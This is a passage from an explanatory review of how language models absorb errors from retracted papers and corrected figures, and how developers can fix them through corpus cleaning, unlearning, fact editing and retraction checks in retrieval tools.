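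Repetition reversed this order. When the prompt contained two copies of the social media table and one government table, all 13 models favoured social media. The shift was almost as large when both copies came from the same user as when they came from different users.

| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average shift compared with one copy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two tables from different users | 33.9 |
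| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 |

The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of independent sources. In the invented case, two web pages with the misprinted dose could outweigh one corrected paper, even if one page had copied the other.

Telling the models not to be influenced by repetition helped but was usually not enough. Fine-tuning one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The test forced models to choose between two equally plausible answers in a table. Repetition may be less effective at establishing a dose that conflicts with everything else a model has learned.

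The preference for official sources may also be weaker in practice. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a real news site had given a different figure, and measured how far its answer moved. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the site's reliability made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.03), and its popularity made only slightly more (0.07).

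The two studies are compatible. Schuster and colleagues used clearly labelled types of source and facts that no model could have learned, while Ashkinaze and colleagues named individual websites and used questions to which the models already had an answer. A model may well favour "government" over "social media user" and still fail to distinguish a careful news site from a careless one. Newer and larger models in the test were better at moving towards the correct answer but no better at weighing sources. The newest, GPT-5, kept a correct answer in 92% of cases when given a wrong one.

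### The 2.18-fold amplification

One published figure appears to measure how much AI systems amplify errors in the literature. Chauhan argues that systems that carry out research can amplify the literature's bias towards positive results 2.18-fold. The argument starts from a gap of 56 percentage points in psychology, where about 92% of published hypotheses appear successful but only about 36% of the studies in a large replication project held up.

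Chauhan then assumes that each stage of an AI system multiplies the distortion, by 1.4 when the system retrieves papers, by 1.3 when it summarises them, and by 1.2 when another model evaluates the result, for a combined factor of 2.18. Chauhan chose these values with related findings in mind, such as a study in which models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries, but none of those findings measures such a multiplier. Chauhan describes the values as first-order estimates and calls for direct measurement.

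Chauhan considers the conclusion robust because lower values still give a product of 1.52 or 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product can never show a reduction. Without that requirement, a system whose final stage halved the distortion would have a product of 0.91.

The figure of 2.18 also can't describe growth in the gap itself. If 36% of the hypotheses are true and a system presents all of them as successful, the gap is 64 points, or 1.14 times the original 56. Multiplying 56 points by 2.18 gives 122, but the difference between two shares can't exceed 100 points. Chauhan says the result is an index and not a probability, but uses the same symbol for the multiplier of 2.18 and the product of 1.22, which makes them easy to confuse.

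The figure of 2.18 covers a single pass through a system. For repeated cycles, Chauhan offers only an analogy with model collapse. Using 2.18 as the amplification in the recursion for a single claim would be a mistake, because any false claim would then grow without limit once models wrote 46% of the text.

Chauhan is more convincing about how false confirmation could arise. If one AI system publishes a claim and another cites it as evidence, the claim can look replicated even though nobody has done a new experiment. Greenberg found the same pattern in papers written by people, where hundreds of citations rested on four studies from one laboratory. AI systems could produce this pattern faster, but Chauhan does not report a case of AI systems doing so.

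### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers have more control over synthetic data than over the web, because they choose the model that writes it, the sources it uses and the checks it has to pass. Checking can reduce errors considerably. Suppose a teacher model, which generates training text for another model, writes 1,000 questions with answers, and 100 of the answers are wrong. If a checker catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones, 20 of the remaining 875 answers are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, which is an amplification of about 0.2 in the recursion.

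This works only if the checker can detect the errors in question. A program can check arithmetic, but a second model that learned the same misprinted dose will accept it. If the checker caught none of the 100 wrong answers and still rejected 5% of the right ones, 10.5% of the remaining answers would be wrong, slightly more than before, and the developer would trust them more. A developer can test the checker by planting known errors of the relevant kind and counting how many it catches.

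Giving the teacher model a source document should reduce the errors it makes up, because it no longer has to answer from memory, but its output then depends on the document's accuracy. A teacher given the uncorrected trial report can turn one wrong number into hundreds of differently worded questions and answers. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, this kind of variety made models use planted facts more widely.

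*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it receives information, directly or through other models, from one that has no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data need not collapse if its teacher learned only from stable sources. But a stable source can still be wrong. The uncorrected trial report will always give the dose as 60, so models could learn from text based on it for many generations without collapsing or ever learning the correct dose.

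## Correcting a corpus, a model or an answer

When tests show that a model repeats an error, a developer can correct the next model's training text, the current model's parameters, or the documents that a search tool adds to the prompt. These remedies differ in cost, reach, speed and how easily anyone can confirm that they worked.

| Where | Cost | Answers it reaches | Speed | Evidence that it worked |
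|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Small per document, but it needs a new training run | All answers from the next model, none from the current one | Usually months | A second search of the corpus, then questions to the new model |
| Model | A short training run and a lot of testing | All answers from that version, with or without search | Probably days or weeks | Only questions, because nobody can look up a fact in the parameters |
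| Answer | A database lookup for each source | Only answers that use fetched documents | As soon as the database has the notice | The list of fetched documents and their labels |

### Dropping, replacing or flagging documents

Retracted papers are easy to drop from a corpus once somebody has found them. Gracia found about 12,200 in peS2o. The developer should keep the retraction notices, which a filter based on OpenAlex's labels would probably delete too.

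Deleting a paper from a corpus leaves in place the texts that repeat its error. In the example where six documents give the misprinted dose of 60 milligrams and one gives the correct dose, a model that matched these frequencies would assign 60 a probability of 86%. If one of the six is the original trial report, deleting it lowers that only to 83%.

Retracting a paper can leave behind many texts that cite it or repeat its findings. The retracted papers in Gracia's OpenAlex sample were each cited more than five times, on average, a year or more after retraction. At that rate, 12,200 papers would have nearly 70,000 such citations. The estimate is rough because a single paper received more than a quarter of the citations in the sample. It also omits earlier citations and texts that repeat a finding without citing the paper.

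A citation index can help a developer find some of these texts. Third Iron's *About Article Retractions* describes a flag for "second order" retractions in LibKey, a service that links library users to articles. The flag marks papers that cite a retracted work. Such a paper may be sound, so a developer should use the flag to decide which papers to check, not which to delete.

Replacing a document is better than deleting it when a correct version exists. For EU law, developers can use the consolidated texts. Publishers sometimes retract a paper and publish a corrected version. Elsevier's *Retractions in scientific publishing* explains that the retraction notice then links to the new version. In the example, the probability of the answer "60" would fall to 71% if the developer replaced the trial report, and to 43% if the developer also corrected two of the copies. A chatbot that gives its most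 probable answer would then switch to "40". The developer should replace the documents after removing near-copies, or the program that removes them may keep the uncorrected version.

Flagging a retracted paper keeps it in the corpus but adds a warning. Labels in a prompt helped most of the models in Gracia's study. But when Slocum and colleagues put warnings in training documents, they did little to keep the model from learning plausible false claims, probably because it still had to predict the false sentences. A developer could exclude those sentences from the training loss, so that the model processes them without being trained to produce them. It is unclear how well this would work, since the title, abstract and discussion may all repeat the claim.

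### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with two sets of questions and answers. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Training changes the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

average log p(answer | question) on the forget set − λ × average log p(answer | question) on the retain set

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The quantity falls when answers in the forget set become less probable or answers in the retain set become more probable. The number λ sets the weight of retaining knowledge relative to forgetting.

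Gradient difference does this directly. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would change a loss, and ordinary training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient difference does that for the retain set and the opposite for the forget set:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (w_r × retain gradient − w_f × forget gradient)

The number η is the size of the step, and w_r and w_f are the weights of the two sets.

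The forget part has no natural stopping point, because log p has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that when a developer trains on the forget set alone, a method known as gradient ascent, the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero. Training pushes against an answer about as strongly after the model has stopped giving it, so it keeps damaging the parameters for no benefit.

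Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less probable. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) gives its loss as

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the unwanted answer. This loss can't fall below zero. With β = 0.3, the push has its full strength at the start, 40% of it when the answer is a hundred times less probable than before, and 12% when it is ten thousand times less probable. As β approaches zero, the push stops weakening and NPO turns into gradient ascent. Developers can add a retain set to NPO as well.

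### Unlearning retracted claims

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests whether these methods remove a scientific claim or only the answers to particular questions about it. Its benchmark, SciUnlearn, covers 76 computer science papers, 78 medical papers and 91 retracted papers. GPT-5 extracted up to five claims from each paper and wrote eight questions about each claim. The questions were multiple-choice, true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank, or about whether a stated reason explains a stated fact. The dataset cost about $37 to make.

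The researchers divided the questions into two sets about the same claims. They trained a model to forget one set and tested it on both. The model should fail on both sets if it had lost the claims, but only on the set it was trained to forget if it had just learned to avoid certain answers.

They used two models, Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B, and both methods included a retain set. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers, before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

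| Model, method and set it was trained to forget | Trained questions | Other questions on the same claims | Claims from cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, gradient difference, set 1 | 87.9 → 44.6 | 84.6 → 78.5 | 87.3 → 86.3 | 58.8 → 58.9 |
| Olmo, gradient difference, set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 | 87.3 → 68.3 | 58.8 → 56.0 |
| Olmo, NPO, set 1 | 87.9 → 62.8 | 84.6 → 75.1 | 87.3 → 68.8 | 58.8 → 55.2 |
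| Olmo, NPO, set 2 | 84.6 → 83.1 | 87.9 → 85.6 | 87.3 → 87.2 | 58.8 → 58.4 |
| Llama, gradient difference, set 1 | 84.6 → 67.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 | 83.7 → 85.0 | 64.8 → 64.7 |
| Llama, gradient difference, set 2 | 76.2 → 59.2 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 83.7 → 87.0 | 64.8 → 63.4 |
| Llama, NPO, set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 | 83.7 → 66.2 | 64.8 → 51.1 |
| Llama, NPO, set 2 | 76.2 → 1.8 | 84.6 → 44.4 | 83.7 → 80.8 | 64.8 → 56.4 |

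Paul and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly suppresses answers to the trained questions and leaves the claims in the model. In the first row, for example, Olmo's score fell by about 43 percentage points on the trained questions but by only six on the others.

Three of the eight runs don't fit that conclusion. Olmo lost 33 points on the untrained questions after gradient difference on set 2. Both Llama runs with NPO failed widely on both sets, but they also lost 8 to 14 points on MMLU, so they had lost much more than the retracted claims. One of them scored 1.8% on its trained questions. A model that had forgotten the claims would score higher by guessing, because it should get half of the true-or-false statements right.

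The runs may differ because of their settings as well as their question sets. With gradient difference, the listed settings weight the retain set three times as heavily as the forget set for question set 1, but only 1.25 times as heavily for set 2. That could explain why forgetting spread further for set 2.

Another doubt is that Olmo may merely have learned to answer "false" to true-or-false statements. In computer science, after gradient difference on set 1, it got 68 of that set's 101 statements wrong and none of the 101 in set 2. Guessing would have produced about 50 errors in each. The published examples from set 1 are all true statements that the model now calls false, and each sample pair has one true statement and one false one. A habit of answering "false" would produce these scores if set 1 has mostly true statements and set 2 mostly false ones. Separate results for true and false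 statements would show whether Olmo had learned this habit.

A model would also be wrong to call a retracted claim false, because the claim may still be true. SciUnlearn does not measure whether a model reports what the other evidence supports.

Two other tests, both small, suggest that unlearning does more than change a few stock answers. In the first, the researchers put the choices of ten multiple-choice questions in every possible order, which made 240 versions. Olmo answered 227 correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. In the second, the expected answers to 50 open questions in computer science became less probable after unlearning.

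Olmo may not have learned the claims from the papers. Paul and colleagues took the papers from Dolma, an open corpus, but the Olmo team collected a new set of scientific PDFs for Olmo 3. Paul and colleagues found that the model gave much higher probabilities to the benchmark than to 97 samples from papers published in 2025. But they had used Olmo's answers to decide which questions to keep, which may explain part of the gap.

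The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers trained the models on retracted papers. The text describes changes to all the parameters, but the table's caption refers to LoRA, a less computationally demanding method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A developer trying to repeat the result would have to ask which is right. The text also describes the papers as retracted after 2024, but the reference list shows that the researchers consulted the Retraction Watch database on 20 May 2024.

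Well-known claims may be the hardest to remove. In computer science, the papers for which forgetting spread to both sets tended to have fewer citations. Paul and colleagues suggest that models learn the claims of highly cited papers more firmly because many other texts in the corpus repeat them. Citation counts only roughly indicate how often a claim is repeated, and the trend did not appear in every comparison.

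Unlearning can also damage knowledge that a developer wants to keep. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 352,961 multiple-choice questions at different distances in meaning from 584 biology topics. When a Llama model was put through each of eight unlearning methods, its accuracy always fell most near the topic it was meant to forget, and less on more distant subjects. The pattern varied by method but was almost the same for three other models. A developer who removes a false claim about one drug should therefore expect the greatest damage to correct answers about similar drugs.

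### Editing a single fact

Editing a model replaces one answer with another, so it suits a corrected number better than a retracted finding that has no replacement. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) proposed an early method that trains a second network to predict the changes to a model's parameters. A year later, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which calculates the change to one layer directly.

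The calculation treats the layer as a table of numbers, W, that turns an internal description of a subject, k, into information about it, Wk. Suppose that the developer wants the layer to produce v for this subject. The smallest change that achieves this is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For another subject with the description m, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀm)/(kᵀk). This change is zero if the two descriptions have nothing in common, and large if they are similar. An edit to one drug's dose could therefore change the dose the model gives for a related drug. ROME uses a weighted version of the formula to reduce such side effects.

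Later methods were designed to edit many facts at once or limit the damage. MEMIT extended ROME to thousands of facts, GRACE stored the edits outside the original parameters, and AlphaEdit allowed only changes that leave a chosen set of other facts intact. Researchers are still studying the side effects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) proposes a way to predict them from how much a model's internal representations of facts overlap, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adjusts an edit together with related facts.

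An edit can also change too little. If an edit changes the daily dose in a model to 40 milligrams, the model should also give the weekly total as 280 milligrams. Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits to check for such consequences. Four of its six criteria cover answers that should change, including logical consequences, questions that combine the edited fact with another, and questions that use a different name for the subject. The other two cover answers that should stay the same.

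*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to two models that write by filling in hidden words in any order, instead of from left to right. It made 100 edits and checked the consequences only when an edit worked. On logical consequences, one model scored 33% and the other 50%, with either of the two editing methods compared. These scores cover only nine facts for the first model and eight for the second, so the true rates could be very different. They still show that a model can give the new answer to a direct question and get its consequences wrong.

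### Checking sources when a question arrives

A search tool can remove a retracted paper before it reaches the model. This was probably the main reason Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers after adding retraction data. The tool has to look up each document's DOI in an up-to-date list of retractions and either leave out the retracted documents or label them.

A retraction label has to appear in the answer as well as in the list of results. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* tested research tools on a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Ai2 Scholar QA mentioned the famous retraction but missed the obscure one. Undermind mentioned only the obscure retraction, because its record for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record for the famous one did not. Scite labelled retracted papers in its search results,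 but its assistant summarised the famous one without a warning.

Uploaded files are harder to check. When Tay uploaded a retracted paper to NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked for a summary, none gave a warning, even for a copy with "RETRACTED" printed across the pages. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may detect the stamp. A copy downloaded before the retraction has no stamp, so the tool would need to find the DOI in the file and look it up.

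Tay recommends leaving retracted papers out by default. If a user needs one for historical reasons, the tool should add the retraction label with ordinary code, rather than rely on the model's judgement, and give the model the retraction notice. Each label should also say when the paper's status was checked, because a journal may later retract a paper that is valid today. For the paper that cited bixonimania, the label could read "Retracted 30 March 2026. Status checked 5 December 2026."

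Corrected figures need a different check. Search tools usually represent each text as a list of numbers and fetch the texts whose lists are most similar to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this method hardly distinguishes a policy that allows 30 days from an amended version that allows 60. It would have the same problem with a trial report whose dose was corrected from 60 milligrams to 40. The paper describes a system, VersionRAG, that records which document replaces which. On questions about documents with several versions, VersionRAG answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

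Even with the right labels, a model may draw the wrong conclusion from a retraction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After each model answered, they withdrew the priority. Sometimes the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same.

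All ten models got the first question right every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases when the answer had to change, but in only 46.7% when it had to stay the same. Many seem to have rejected the candidate along with the withdrawn reason. When the models wrote a short explanation before answering, the 46.7% rose to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding an average of 3.2 percentage points across four kinds of task. Fine-tuning on examples worked much better, but mostly for the kind of task in the examples.

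A model that learns of the PREDIMED retraction might likewise reject the benefits of the Mediterranean diet, even though the corrected version of the trial also reported them. The models that Park and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, it seems safer to remove a retracted paper before the model answers than to ask the model to revise an answer that relied on it.

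### What current products offer

Companies that make literature tools use both methods. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states that the Web of Science Research Assistant excludes retracted papers from its responses. EndNote, Clarivate's reference manager, puts the retracted papers in a user's library into a separate group and warns users when they insert one into a Word document. EBSCO, which runs databases for libraries, compares DOIs with lists of retractions and flags retracted papers in search results and on their records.

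Other tools check a manuscript before publication. According to Merops' *Retraction Watch checks* (2026), the Merops software now compares references with the Retraction Watch database and links each retracted paper to its retraction notice. It can check a reference only if the reference includes a DOI or the software can find one.

Elicit's handling of retracted papers is less clear. It searches 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, and updates them weekly for most of its functions. Its help centre has no article on retracted papers, and its change log (Elicit, 2026) lists no retraction check up to the end of September. The company may filter or label retracted papers without mentioning it there. A user could also set up one of Elicit's new scheduled tasks to repeat a retraction check every week.

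For general chatbots, the check can be an optional add-on. The *Scholar Sidekick* page in Anthropic's directory of add-ons for Claude describes a tool that looks up a citation in Crossref and Retraction Watch data. The tool reports corrections and expressions of concern as well as retractions, so it could reveal a corrigendum to a drug trial. It helps only people who have installed it, and only when the model or the user runs the check.

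### Choosing a correction

A developer who has found an error in a model's answers can proceed in this order:

1. Ask the question with search off and with search on, to locate the error.
2. Write down what a correct answer would be now.
3. Correct or remove the fetched documents first, because this is quick and easy to undo.
4. Search the corpus for the error and its copies, and correct them before the next training run.
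5. Change the current model only if it repeats the error without search and the error could do serious harm before the next model is ready.

The details depend on the kind of error.

| | Retracted trial | Corrected number | Nonsense phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | What the remaining evidence supports, or that nobody knows | The corrected number | The ordinary term, or that the phrase has no meaning |
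| In answers | Leave the trial out, or label it with the date of its retraction | Fetch the latest version and show its date | Search the model's output for the phrase |
| In the corpus | Drop the trial, keep the notice, and look for texts that repeat the finding | Replace the old version and correct the copies | Extract the scanned pages again, and keep articles that explain the error |
| In the model | Unlearning, as a last resort | An edit to the fact | Usually nothing |

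For a retracted trial, the second step can take the longest, because somebody still has to judge what the other trials support, even after a model has unlearned the retracted one.

Editing a model is best suited to correcting a number, because the developer knows exactly what the new answer should be. If the assistant always fetches a current document before answering questions about doses, the developer may not need to edit the model.

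A phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" appears when a model helps somebody write a paper and seldom comes up in a question. An ordinary text search of the model's draft can therefore catch it before the user sees it. The software should suggest a replacement but let the user decide, because the user may be writing about the error.

### Tests after the correction

The developer should run the same tests on the model before and after the change, since the old model may already fail some of them. The first tests are paraphrases of the question, worded in ways the developer did not use in training. They should include open questions and equal numbers of true and false statements, so that a model can't pass by always answering "false". If the old dose appears in none of 300 answers to varied questions, the true rate at which the model gives it is probably below 1%.

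The second group of tests consists of questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact. If the corrected dose is 40 milligrams a day, the model should give a weekly total of 280 milligrams and recommend two 20-milligram tablets a day. An answer of 420 milligrams or three tablets would mean it is still using the misprinted dose. For a retracted trial, the developer can ask for a treatment recommendation and check that the model still uses the sound evidence.

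The last group covers general ability. A broad test such as MMLU can detect damage as severe as that in the Llama runs, but it may miss a few wrong doses. The developer should also ask the model about similar drugs, where the correction is most likely to cause new errors, and keep a copy of the old parameters in case the new model gets those doses wrong.
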